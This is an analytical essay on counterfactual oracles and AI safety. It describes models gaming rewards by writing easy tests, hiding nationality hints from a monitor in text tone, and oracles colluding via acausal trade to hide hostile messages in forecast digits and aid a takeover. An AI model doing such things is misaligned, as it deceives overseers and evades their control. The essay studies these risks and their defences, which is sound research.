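Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners that should care only about the present would sacrifice current performance to make later rounds easier. In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. This adds more than 0.25 to its expected squared error now but removes the other number's variance from its later error.

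The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Current move | Reward if it cooperated last round | Reward if it defected last round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | −1 |
| Defect | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. A myopic agent should still defect, so Krueger and colleagues counted frequent cooperation as a failure.

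Learners trained by ordinary gradient methods almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, running 10, 100 or 1,000 learners at once. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed because selection between them rewarded far-sighted behaviour, even though each was still training only on its immediate reward.

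The learners failed even when selection took place after every round and so could not add up rewards over time. Krueger and colleagues suggest this may be because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its latest reward tends to be higher. To test this, they used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, and set it to ignore future rewards. When the agent started with an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and with its previous move set to "cooperate", it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without this set-up, it always learned to defect. A method that ignores future rewards can therefore still produce far-sighted behaviour, but the experiment does not show that this is likely.

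Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. A learner that makes the next round easier then helps whichever learner arrives next. Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of the ordinary learners, except that with ten learners and selection after every round, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the Q-learning test, no run with context swapping was mostly cooperative.

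The remedy did not work in their third experiment, a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its subject and affected how often they came back. Over 20 trials with 20 learners each, population-based training reached high accuracy sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. This extra change occurred only among learners that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, perhaps because weaker learners could not exploit the effect. Krueger and colleagues built the effects of articles on users into the simulation, so the experiment shows how selection amplifies them but not how large they are on a real news service.

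Carlsmith later used the tests to argue that developers should not assume the intuitive and incentivized episodes are the same. He thinks selection between models will often be much weaker than gradient descent, and that researchers' informal selection of their favourite algorithms is weak enough to ignore when estimating how likely scheming is. An oracle's builders have less reason to ignore selection between models, because they may have only about a hundred labels a year for gradient descent.

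Suppose the builders run 20 versions of an oracle in 20 towns and keep the version with the best average score. A version that had frightened its town into permanent shortages would average about 0.98, against 0.79 for an honest one, and would win. The builders could instead have all 20 versions answer the same questions, show people answers from only one of them, and compare the versions on the erased episodes. A frightened town would then be equally easy for every version to predict. However, a version could still gain by pushing the town into a state that it predicts better than its rivals do.

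### Models that look further ahead than their training

A model may also care about later episodes even if its training never rewards it for doing so. Hubinger said that if population-based training produces a far-sighted model, the designers specified the wrong objective, whereas if ordinary training does, it is the kind of inner alignment failure described earlier. He found the latter quite plausible because far-sighted models might be simpler.

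Wei Dai doubted this, because a model probably has some parameters that control how far ahead it plans, and gradient descent could make it slightly more myopic at each training step until it is completely myopic. Hubinger replied that current reinforcement learning has a discount factor for each step within an episode but none between episodes. If a model works in the real world, where its actions in one episode affect the next, he thought it would naturally keep applying the same discount past the end of the episode. Wei Dai answered that a counterfactual oracle trained by supervised learning may have no steps within an episode, and so no such discount to extend.

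The petrol example suggests that gradient descent might push in the direction Wei Dai described without pushing hard enough. Let δ be the weight that the oracle gives to next week's reward, relative to this week's. Suppose now that readers react smoothly, so that each percentage point of exaggeration in a read forecast raises next week's expected score by 0.002. Exaggerating by d, as a fraction, costs d² in this week's expected score if E occurs. The oracle therefore chooses d to maximise

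0.99 · δ · 0.2d − d²,

which gives d = 0.099δ. With δ at 10%, it exaggerates by about one percentage point, and its expected squared error rises from 0.2100 to 0.2101. With δ at 1%, the error rises by only about 0.000001. A few hundred labels provide almost no pressure against such a small effect. Yet the earlier table shows that a δ of 1% is enough to make an oracle prefer a release message, if it can find one.

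Carlsmith gives arguments for and against expecting a trained model's goals to stay within one episode. Goals do not usually come with a time limit. A model that learns to solve the maths problem it is given might still care whether somebody solves it after the episode ends. A model may also measure time in steps or words, so a limit learned in training might not match any period of calendar time. On the other hand, training penalises a model whenever it gives up reward in the current episode for the sake of later ones.

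Carlsmith also describes how training could actively favour goals that extend beyond the episode. Suppose a model knows how its developers train it and has a goal that leads to imperfect scores. If its goal reached further into the future, the model might decide to score well for now to avoid being changed. This would improve its training performance, so gradient descent could extend the goal's time horizon. He doubts that it always could, because gradient descent makes tiny adjustments, and a slightly longer time horizon might not improve the model's score at all.

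He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation and was trained with human feedback on long, varied real-world tasks. He called this a gut estimate and thought that shorter tasks could reduce the risk. An oracle trained on single forecasts is much closer to the safer, short-task case. However, its builders may start from a model that other developers trained on long tasks, and that model could already have long-term aims.

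### Training methods that keep the horizon short

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes an agent that has no incentive to seek power outside its room. A human operator sits in the closed room with the agent and gives it rewards. The agent cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and leaving ends the episode. By then all its rewards for that episode are fixed, so it gains nothing from persuading the operator to do something outside. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run on a real computer.

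*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) adds the condition that the agent must believe outside events cannot affect its rewards. An agent that thinks its reward is whatever number the computer has stored, rather than the number the operator gave, could see a use for changing that number later. An oracle that made the same mistake about its judge would have a reason to influence its readers, even if it cared only about the current episode.

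In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a more practical method on language models, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. It is for agents that take several steps in an episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the total reward from the current step and all later ones. MONA trains each step only on its own reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. The agent can still learn to make plans, but only those that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

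In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured reward rose. Its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

In another experiment, models rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then made decisions from the rewritten text. The researchers had created data in which nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to hide hints about nationality in the tone of its rewrite, which a monitoring model did not detect. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score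 hardly changed.

The method works only if the approval does not depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the result as the approval, the model learned to pass hints to the copy, and the cheating returned. An oracle's builders could make the same mistake by rewarding an answer for how well later episodes went, even if a frozen model answered the questions in those episodes.

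MONA and erasure both prevent an AI from earning reward through the consequences of its actions. MONA gives the reward without waiting for those consequences. The counterfactual oracle is rewarded after the outcome is known, but its answer cannot have affected that outcome. An oracle that gives one answer per episode has no later steps for MONA to remove, so MONA is more relevant to an oracle that searches for information or asks its own sub-questions before it answers.

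Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that their method removes an incentive from training but does not guarantee that the model lacks far-sighted aims. It also cannot stop cheating within a single step, and it gives up good strategies that no overseer would recognise as good. They advised against using it for the AI systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor in other ways.

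### How to test an oracle for far-sighted aims

The builders can start by testing the whole training procedure, including any step in which they choose between versions of the model. They could simulate a thousand towns in two groups. In one group, a frightening forecast makes a shortage the next week nearly certain, as in the two-week example. In the other, forecasts have no effect on the following week. They would train one model on each group and then ask both about ordinary weeks in which the chance of a shortage is 30% if the forecast goes unread. If the first model consistently gives higher forecasts, the procedure is probably rewarding influence across episodes. The builders don't have to wait for real outcomes, because they are comparing the two models' answers.

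Testing the finished oracle requires giving it a choice between present and future reward. Carlsmith suggests asking whether a model that collects gold coins would give up some coins now to get more later, and how its answer changes with the length of its training episodes. The builders could ask an oracle the same question twice, telling it once that many more questions will follow and once that this is the last. A myopic oracle should give the same forecast both times.

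They can also check whether such tests work by deliberately training a model to value later rewards. One team would train this model, and another would try to detect the aim and train it away without knowing what triggers the behaviour. Carlsmith proposes this kind of contest for planted bad behaviour in general.

If the builders find a far-sighted aim in testing, they can train against it by penalising answers that sacrifice accuracy in the current episode. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that understands this and cares about later episodes could give myopic answers in every test, so the builders would learn most by testing early and repeating the tests as the model becomes more capable.

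## Running more than one oracle

An oracle that cares only about its own episode still forecasts a world in which other oracles may be answering questions. When its answer is erased, people can still read the others. This is why Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid the operators to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure.

### Why nobody should ask again

As before, E₁ and E₂ are the two oracles' erasure events, each with probability ε. If the operators ask the second oracle whenever E₁ occurs, the first oracle's best answer is

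𝔼(F | E₁) = ε · 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂) + (1 − ε) · 𝔼(F | E₁, not E₂).

Only the first term describes the world the operators are asking about, and with ε at 1%, its weight is 0.01.

The fictional company makes a profit of 6 if nobody reads a forecast and 4.2 + 0.6o if people read a forecast of o. Suppose the operators ask a second oracle when the first one's answer goes unread, but never ask a third. The second oracle then does best by answering 6. People read that answer 99 times in 100, which makes the profit 7.8, so the first oracle does best by answering 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6, or about 7.78. Each further oracle the operators are prepared to ask changes the first oracle's answer again.

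| Oracles the operators would ask in turn | First oracle's answer | Profit after people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 7.78 | 8.87 |
| 3 | 8.86 | 9.51 |
| 4 | 9.51 | 9.91 |
| No limit | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The operators would break the rule only after an erasure, about once in a hundred questions. But the first oracle answers before the draw that decides whether its answer is erased, so its forecast reflects what the operators would do after an erasure, and people read that distorted forecast in all the other episodes.

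The figure of 10.5 is at least accurate once people have read it. The harm is plainer when several forecasts would be accurate. In the bank example, depositors would react to a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% in a way that made it accurate. If the chance of a run without any forecast is 55%, operators who always ask again will bring the first oracle's answer down to 10%. If it is 65%, they will bring it up to 90%. Neither oracle is manipulating anybody, since the first cannot affect what the second writes. The forecasts still drift, as they would if the model had trained on answers that people had read.

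Operators can break the rule without noticing because, as Rubi and Johannes point out, an oracle's answers to different questions may be logically connected. If an erasure hides the forecast of a company's profit, operators who then ask about its revenue and costs can work out the profit by subtraction. A single draw should therefore cover all connected questions. In *Contest*, Armstrong told entrants that they generally couldn't use other oracles on the same problem, and that anyone who wanted to use several had to explain why it would work.

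### Oracles with different owners

A rule for one group of operators does not bind others. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. OpenAI's oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own forecast, but it accounts for people seeing DeepMind's. DeepMind's oracle likewise accounts for people seeing OpenAI's forecast but not its own. The only stable pairs of forecasts are fixed points.

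Suppose two firms forecast the fictional company's profit with independent 1% draws, and investors respond to the average of whatever forecasts they can read. When the first firm's answer is hidden, people still read the second firm's answer o₂ in 99 cases out of 100, so the first oracle's best answer is

o₁ = 0.99 · (4.2 + 0.6o₂) + 0.01 · 6.

The second oracle's best answer has the same form. If both start at 6, training moves them to 7.78, then 8.84, then 9.47, and they settle at 10.39. A single ordinary network that learned from every episode, whether or not its answer was read, would settle at the same figure. The pair therefore gets no benefit from the erasures, even though each oracle trains only on its own erased episodes.

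In the bank example, two such oracles can sustain a panic. Suppose the chance of a run is 10% if neither of two newspapers prints a forecast. If both newspapers' oracles forecast 10%, neither can do better by changing its answer. The same is true if both forecast about 88%. When an erasure hides one newspaper's forecast, depositors still read the other's, so a run remains very likely and the hidden forecast scores well.

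Only a joint erasure can show either oracle the calm world, and joint erasures are rare.

| Oracles with independent 1% draws | Chance that all the answers are hidden | Share of one oracle's labels from a world with no forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | All |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Three firms that each forecast the same company once a week would wait about 19,000 years for a week in which all three forecasts were erased. Erasing more answers helps little. If two firms each erased half of their answers, their forecasts for the company would still settle at about 7.3.

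The firms could instead share one draw. They would all have to store their answers before an agreed time, and then a public random number that none of them controls would decide for everybody. When E occurs, all the forecasts disappear together, so each oracle learns the unread profit of 6. The drawback is that nobody has a forecast in one week out of a hundred, and those are the weeks when a trader would gain most from having one. A firm could therefore profit by secretly keeping its own draw. People would then read its forecast in 99 of every 100 shared erasures, and all the answers would return to 10.39.

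Oracles still need a shared draw even if each one ignores its own existence. Rubi and Johannes argue that each of n such oracles would predict a world containing the other n − 1, and that the forecasts would end up n steps along the same path towards a fixed point. The same can happen with a lone oracle, because people would want to build a replacement, which would reason in the same way.

### Oracles that consult oracles

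Hubinger's contest entry has oracles answer parts of one another's questions on purpose. It applies erasure to *iterated amplification*, a training scheme in which a person splits a hard question into parts, gives them to an AI, and combines the AI's answers. The AI then learns to imitate the person's combined answer.

Let M be the oracle and Q a question. If E occurs, M(Q) stays hidden and a person answers Q, with permission to ask M about anything except Q itself. Hubinger writes the person's answer as H(Q | M). A program then computes the loss

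L = d(H(Q | M), M(Q)),

where d measures the distance between two pieces of text. Each sub-question has its own erasure draw. When that draw hides a sub-answer, somebody answers the sub-question in the same way, perhaps by asking still smaller ones.

The scheme takes little human time. Suppose each question splits into ten parts, down to three levels below the main question. With ε at 1%, an erased main question takes 1.1 human answers on average, because people can read the oracle's replies to nearly all the parts. Over time the oracle would learn to immediately give the answer that a person with many assistants would have reached.

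Wei Dai worried that the oracle might slant a sub-answer to make the main answer easier to predict, since the person who reads the sub-answers then writes the answer that the main forecast must match. Christiano replied that each run of the oracle should be maximising its reward on its own question alone. An oracle that maximised its reward across several questions would be a problem in any case, because it could also use one question to make the next one easier.

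Christiano is right about a perfectly myopic oracle, but the two cases differ if the oracle is slightly less myopic. Suppose the person would answer a yes-or-no main question with "yes" 60% of the time, and a slanted sub-answer would make "yes" certain. The slant raises the main forecast's expected score, 1 − (F − o)², from 0.76 to 1. Suppose it also lowers the sub-answer's own score by 0.25, which matters only in the 1% of cases where the sub-answer is hidden. The main question has already been erased, so its reward is certain to count, and an oracle that gives that reward a weight of just over 1% will slant the sub-answer. If the main question instead came a week later, its reward would count only 1% of the time, and the oracle would slant the sub-answer only if it valued the main reward more than the sub-answer's.

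Wei Dai offered other reasons for treating nested questions as more dangerous. For example, an oracle might care about its performance on a fixed set of inputs. It could then improve that performance by influencing the person's answer, but not by influencing the next question, which only changes which inputs it receives. Christiano called this kind of argument "a doomed game". He wanted to know which models training would find, and distrusted any inference that a model will not manipulate because manipulation earns no reward.

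Another commenter described a failure that can occur even if the oracle has no interest in other questions. The oracle could answer everything with a text that persuades the reader to give that same text as the answer. The person reads it as a sub-answer and copies it out, so the main forecast, which is the same text, matches perfectly. If the oracle expects its other runs to write this text, writing it is also the best answer for the current run, much as forecasting 88% was for each newspaper.

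Hubinger's first response was to reward the oracle only if every sub-answer is hidden too, so that nobody would have read any of its writing in a rewarded episode. Wei Dai objected that people would then have to do the entire tree of work themselves. In the example with ten parts and three further levels, they would have to write 1,111 answers instead of 1.1, and the chance of all 1,111 being erased at once is one in 10²²²². Each additional level multiplies the work by about ten. The people would run out of time, and the oracle would correctly predict an unfinished answer. Hubinger had also suggested raising the erasure rate, or the size of the reward, at deeper levels, so that most of the expected reward came from complete erasures. Wei Dai saw no point in approximating a target that made no sense, and thought it better for the oracle to predict what some people would write after thinking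 normally for a while, and Hubinger conceded the point.

His next proposal made the oracles compete. Each run's loss would be its own distance minus the average distance of the other erased runs in the same tree. The losses add up to zero, and a trick that makes every run's answer easier to predict gives no run an advantage. But Hubinger himself pointed out that the subtracted term does not depend on the run's own answer, so gradient descent makes the same adjustments with or without it. The term would restrain only a model that was already trying to minimize the stated loss.

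*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) develops the competitive idea for forecasts that guide a choice. Suppose a board wants to pick the project that is more likely to succeed, and the real chances are 50% for project A and 25% for project B. A single oracle is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it is honest, the board picks A and the expected score is −0.69. If it claims that A has only a 20% chance, the board picks B, whose failure is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56.

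Two oracles now forecast both projects, and each earns its own score minus the other's. For each project, the board believes the more favourable forecast. If one oracle understates A, the honest one still reports 50%, so the board still picks A, and the dishonest oracle scores −0.92 to the honest one's −0.69. A lie that changed the board's choice would also gain nothing, because both scores would improve equally. Hudson proves that with two or more oracles, honesty is an equilibrium, and that in every equilibrium the board picks the project it would prefer if it knew the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only competitive ones of this form can achieve that.

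Hudson's proofs assume that the oracles all know the same things. In experiments on a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained on the competitive score kept improving, while ordinary ones learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Competition would not calm the depositors in the bank example, though, because if both newspapers print 90%, both scores are zero and neither oracle gains by printing anything else.

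### Cooperation without communication

The oracles considered so far treat one another's answers as given. A more sophisticated oracle might reason that a similar oracle, facing a similar question, will choose as it does. Hofstadter (1985) called this kind of reasoning *superrationality* in *Metamagical Themas*. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who think alike can each conclude that they will make the same choice, and so cooperate without communicating. The literature uses the term *acausal trade* for cases where agents that cannot communicate each do what the other wants based on such predictions.

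In 2019 Armstrong argued that this kind of reasoning would break his own design, even with only two counterfactual oracles. Each would write a message that leads its readers to build a hostile AI, which would then give the other oracle a perfect score. An oracle earns nothing when people read its own message, but it benefits when they read only the other's.

The table shows the first oracle's expected reward with independent 1% draws. An honest forecast has an expected score of 0.79, as in the petrol example. A hostile message scores 0 if nobody builds the hostile AI. If the AI is built, it gives a hidden oracle a score of 1 if that oracle also wrote a hostile message and 0 otherwise.

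| First oracle's answer | Second oracle is honest | Second oracle writes a hostile message |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.0079 | 0.0001 |
| Hostile message | 0 | 0.0099 |

If the first oracle expects an honest partner, it does best by being honest. If it assumes both will choose alike, only the matching outcomes are possible, and 0.0099 is more than 0.0079.

The trade works only if both oracles can write such a message and the hostile AI takes control before the hidden oracle's episode ends. The oracles also gain nothing if honest forecasts score above 0.99, so they have little reason to trade on easy questions. Armstrong noted that an oracle could put the message in the least significant digits of its forecast, where it would barely reduce accuracy. Rounding answers to whole percentages would leave only 101 possible replies, far too few to describe an AI. The danger is much greater when oracles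 write essays or computer programs.

A shared draw removes the gain shown in the table, because the two answers are always hidden together. Armstrong thought that a single global draw, or even a single oracle, would not be enough unless the oracle was sure that no others existed. Otherwise its message could describe an AI that searches for other oracles and rewards those that would have done the same. One reader remarked that an oracle that knows little about the world is more likely to suspect that others exist, so the problem might appear early. Armstrong replied that the hostile AI would have to arrive in time, which he did not think very probable at first.

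A comment under *Oracle paper* extends the reasoning to the past. Let K be the set of answers that raise the chance of release for all later oracles. An oracle that considers giving an answer in K may reason that earlier oracles probably thought the same way, in which case one of them may already be free and about to release it, in the moments before its own shutdown. Its answer doesn't change what happened, but it changes the oracle's estimate of what happened. The commenter's condition for trouble is

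P(an earlier oracle answered in K | this one does) > P(an earlier oracle answered in K).

Even a small difference in the chance of rescue can matter, because the expected reward for an honest answer is small when erasure is rare. Suppose the oracle estimates that an imminent rescue, worth a reward of 1, has a 0.1% chance if it answers honestly and a 1% chance if it answers in K. The honest petrol forecast then has an expected reward of about 0.009, and the answer in K has 0.010. With an erasure rate of 10%, the honest forecast would have an expected reward of about 0.08, far more than the answer in K.

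### Refusing every deal

A developer can prevent trades between its own oracles by building each one to consider only what its answer causes, a rule known as causal decision theory. Another developer's oracle may instead follow *functional decision theory*, under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its reasoning wherever that reasoning takes place. Armstrong showed that one such oracle can draw a causal oracle into a trade. It commits itself to the hostile message, and the causal oracle, which can read its code, finds that it will now get a reward of 0.0099 for joining in and 0.0001 for staying honest.

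Armstrong's own remedy is a hybrid he called anti-FDT. The oracle first assumes that it, and anything that reasons as it does, will give a fixed default answer, such as a blank. It works out how the rest of the world would respond, then holds that response fixed and picks the answer that scores best. An oracle whose partner gives a blank answer has no reason to write a hostile message, so it answers honestly. The best reply to an honest partner is also an honest answer.

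This rule works against a partner that responds to incentives. A partner that pretends it would write the hostile message regardless can still succeed unless the oracle recognises the pretence, and somebody might build a partner that really would write it regardless. The rule also gives the oracle a slightly false picture, because a clever partner will respond to the answer the oracle eventually gives, not to the blank. Armstrong warned that the rule was a bad decision theory for general use and that an agent following it would try to design a successor that does not. The oracle's builders would have to keep checking that training had not removed the rule.

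Low-bandwidth oracles benefit less because they can split a dangerous message between them. If each sees the previous answer before adding its own part, they can do this with purely causal reasoning.

Erased episodes do little to help engineers choose between these kinds of reasoning. Rubi and Johannes hope that ordinary training produces causal oracles, because the outcomes in the training data are the same whatever the model predicts. They add that a clever acausal oracle would give the same answers on that data and behave differently only later, when it could gain from doing so. Myopia would not protect against such an oracle either, because the oracle could give up some accuracy on the present question, taking its choice as evidence that its other runs, past and future, are doing the same for it.

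Armstrong's hybrid also has to know which oracle it is. An agent unsure whether it is the real machine in the laboratory or a simulated copy will look for the policy that is best for all the copies, and so return to superrational reasoning. Armstrong suggested telling the oracle which box it is in, at what time and for which question, and instructing it to act on that description even if it is false. A commenter doubted that this would work for a model trained by supervised learning, because a distant superintelligence could simulate the same model with the same instruction in its input.

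## Predicting a future that other AI systems may shape

The oracles in these trades write hostile messages deliberately, but an honest oracle can also deliver one. If a hostile AI is going to write the text the oracle has to predict, an accurate prediction contains the hostile AI's words. Erasure keeps people from reading the answer, but it can't stop somebody from building a hostile AI before the judge scores that answer.

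### How the message reaches its readers

Take cousin_it's idea of predicting the message that users will write to their past selves, with a year between the question and the message.

1. In March, researchers ask the oracle what message they will write next March if they don't see its answer.
2. The oracle considers the erased case. The researchers work without its help, and in the autumn a hostile AI takes over their computers.
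3. Next March, the hostile AI writes the message in the researchers' names. It describes a promising project that would produce a copy of the hostile AI.
4. The oracle gives this text as its answer, or the closest version it can work out.
5. The random draw leaves the answer visible. The researchers read it, carry out the project and build the hostile AI months before it would otherwise have existed.

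The oracle has made an honest prediction and earned its reward as the designers intended. It doesn't need to be as capable as the hostile AI to cause harm, since even a rough imitation of a manipulative message could be harmful.

The hostile AI gains nothing in its own world from step 3. It exists in the erased case, where its message goes to a judge, and the message helps only a copy of it in the world where people read the answer. Wei Dai pointed out that the danger therefore depends on how the hostile AI handles *counterfactual mugging*. In this thought experiment, a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for £100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you £10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. An AI that would pay has the same kind of reason to write the message, while an AI that cares only about the world it is in does not. But writing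 a message takes a victorious AI almost no effort, so it would need to care only slightly about the other world.

### How often an answer would be hostile

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI willing to write such a message takes over within the next month. If the oracle draws one message at random from its predicted distribution, people have a 1% chance of reading a hostile one. The contestant Gurkenglas noted that reading one sample is as risky as living through the month it describes. But people could read a new sample every day of that month, and with 30 independent samples, the chance of reading at least one hostile message is 26%.

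The samples may not be independent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), a long study of how people could safely use AI systems that only predict, considers a model that can already predict with certainty whether a hostile AI is coming when its users can't. Either all its samples are hostile or none are, so reading 30 is no riskier than reading one.

Asking for the single most likely message is much worse. People might write any of an enormous number of messages, so each one has a tiny probability. A hostile AI that wants the oracle to predict its message can choose one text, which then has a probability of nearly 1%, so the oracle would give that text every time. This assumes that the oracle can work out which text the AI would choose, and that different possible hostile AIs would choose the same one. A commenter suggested that competition between these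 AIs might create enough noise to offer some protection.

### The bucket chain

In the *Contest* thread, cousin_it warned that hostile messages could travel back in time through many oracles. Suppose somebody asks an oracle for a year-ahead prediction every January and July, and a hostile AI would arise on its own in the spring of 2060. The AI writes the message of July 2060, which the oracle predicts in July 2059. People read the prediction and build the AI that autumn, in time for it to write the message of January 2060, which the oracle predicts in January 2059. Each step makes the AI arrive about six months earlier, so a message could travel back thirty years in about sixty steps.

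A simple model shows how much the chain adds to the risk. Let a be the chance that a willing hostile AI arises during an oracle's prediction period without help from any oracle. Let r be the chance that people who read a hostile message build the AI in time for it to write the previous oracle's message. If p is the chance that a sampled answer is hostile, and the line of overlapping oracles is long, then

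p = a + (1 − a)(1 − ε) · r · p.

The second term covers cases where no hostile AI arises by itself, but people read a later oracle's hostile answer and act on it. With a and ε both at 1%, the results are:

| Chance that readers build the AI in time (r) | Chance that an answer is hostile (p) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 100% | 50% |

The chain is disastrous if hostile messages nearly always work, but adds little if half of them fail. It also needs a hostile AI to start it, so p is zero when a is zero. This matches Armstrong's initial conclusion that the chain can bring a hostile AI forward in time but can't create one. He later added that oracles that trade with each other could create one directly.

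cousin_it was especially worried about projects that rely on oracles to build a safe AI. In the erased case, such a project loses its main tool, so a hostile AI is more likely to arise there than in the world where people read the answers. That raises a.

As a precaution, cousin_it considered using only short-range oracles and never asking one a question during the period another is predicting. This would require worldwide coordination, and safety today would depend on people keeping to the rule in future, when they would be tempted to bend it. cousin_it concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers, counterfactual or not. Wei Dai replied that this was too categorical, because such oracles might still be the best option, depending on the probabilities. The table supports Wei Dai's view, since the same chain can barely change the risk or multiply it by fifty.

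### Pausing after an erasure

cousin_it then accepted a repair that came out of the discussion. Whenever an erasure hides the answer of an oracle that predicts N days ahead, its users stop using oracles for N days, and insurance against erasure covers their losses. No later oracle is then operating in the world that the hidden answer describes, so the second term in the formula disappears and p falls to a. Between erasures, people can use oracles as often as they like.

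An erasure pauses the oracle until the outcome is known, so it costs more the further ahead the oracle predicts. If people ask one question a day and ε is 1%, an erasure happens after 100 days on average. A week-ahead oracle would be available about 93% of the time, but a year-ahead oracle only about 22% of the time. Suppose the service is worth £10,000 a day. A year's pause costs £3.65 million, so a fair premium to insure against a 1% chance of it is £36,500 a day, more than three times what the service is worth. For the week-ahead oracle, the premium is £700 a day. Users could make the year-ahead oracle affordable by erasing only one answer in 10,000, but it would then have very few outcomes to learn from.

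The pause has to cover everyone's oracles, not just those of the group whose answer disappeared. It also doesn't solve the single-step problem described at the start, in which a hostile AI that arises within the period writes the predicted message.

### Armstrong's other ways to break the chain

Armstrong also suggested rewarding oracles only when an erasure hides every oracle's answer published during the prediction period, though the designers would have to define which oracles count. Everyone could also agree on a date that no prediction period will cover, which would protect all earlier oracles unless a hostile AI arose by itself before then. He also suggested having oracles predict only a few minutes ahead, which would leave a hostile AI hardly any time to act. He therefore thought it reasonable to allow longer answers when the prediction period is shorter.

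His analysis also covers an oracle that helps the hostile AI deliberately. A hostile AI that takes over during an erased episode can give the oracle a perfect score if the oracle's hidden answer contained a message that would have led readers to build the AI. In the petrol example, an honest forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.79. If there is a 1% chance that such an AI takes over, cooperating adds 0.01 × 0.21 = 0.0021 to the expected score. A forecast that is off by d loses d² in the other 99% of cases, so the oracle gains by changing its forecast to carry the message as long as the change is smaller than about 4.6 percentage points. Rounding to whole percentages, the precaution described earlier, would leave only nine forecasts in that range, enough for a message of about three bits.

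Armstrong proposed deterring this with a shutdown system that cancels the oracle's whole reward if a takeover seems imminent. The oracle would earn its reward gradually over the year, with early rewards counting far more than late ones. If the weight of the reward halves every month and a hostile AI takes control after six months, the hostile AI can improve only the last 1.5% of the oracle's total reward, and a 0.4% chance of shutdown is enough to make cooperating worse for the oracle than refusing. This works only on an oracle that compares the rewards of cooperating and refusing, because an honest predictor would copy the hostile AI's text anyway.

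### Control of the training signal

A hostile party could also influence an oracle that never predicts text. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai lists a problem called "Reward Takeover on Real Earth". The oracle predicts that a hostile agent, such as a misaligned AI or an unfriendly government, will take control of its training data or reward, and it gives answers that benefit that agent at the expense of the oracle's users.

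The oracle's best-scoring answer is the expected value of what the judge will record, which may differ from what actually happens. Suppose a company will make a profit of 6, but there is a 2% chance that a hostile party will control the judge's data and record a profit of 1,000. The best-scoring forecast is then 0.98 × 6 + 0.02 × 1,000, or about 25.9. If the judge rejects any figure above 20, the hostile party can raise the forecast only to about 6.3.

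A government or company that already exists can manipulate the oracle's forecasts without solving counterfactual mugging. The oracle learns from erased episodes and then answers questions in read ones, so anyone who falsifies the outcomes it learns from will benefit from its later forecasts. If 30 of 100 yes-or-no outcomes are "yes" and somebody changes ten of the others to "yes", the trained forecast moves from about 30% to about 40%. Random erasure makes this attack easier, because the attacker has to corrupt only the few outcomes that the oracle learns from.

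### Predictors that suspect a simulation

Another problem on Wei Dai's list, "Benign Induction", concerns an oracle that believes its world is probably a simulation, or a copy of Earth that aliens keep as a kind of zoo. It might also believe that whoever runs this world will change its training signal at a particular moment. The oracle can't tell the real Earth from the copies, so it gives the answer that the changed signal would reward, even on the real Earth, where that answer could help the aliens take over.

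Erasure doesn't help, because whoever runs the simulation also decides what the judge records after an erasure. Past accuracy doesn't help either, since every copy would have had the same accurate record until the chosen moment.

Hubinger and colleagues call a similar problem *anthropic capture*, and trace it to how a model understands the source of its data. One model might assume that its data come from a specific physical process, such as a program that collects web pages, and predict only what that process will collect next. Another might consider every possible source of its data, including simulations. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer the first kind, but don't know how to make sure that training produces it. A model might never consider simulations because considering them doesn't improve its training performance, but a model that searches very generally for explanations would consider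 them anyway. The researchers think that being confident about which kind of model training has produced will probably require tools for examining how a model works internally.

### Asking about a world without hostile AI

Users of a model that predicts what will follow from a given set of observations could choose observations that make a hostile AI unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest observations of a collapse in AI investment, a disaster that destroys chip factories, or even a nuclear war after which surviving safety researchers continue their work.

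The difficulty is that users can specify only what the model would observe, such as news reports of a war, and a sufficiently capable hostile AI could fake those reports. Let b be the model's probability that such an AI already exists, and c the probability of the observations if it does not. If the AI would certainly fake them, the probability that it is behind them is

b / (b + (1 − b) · c).

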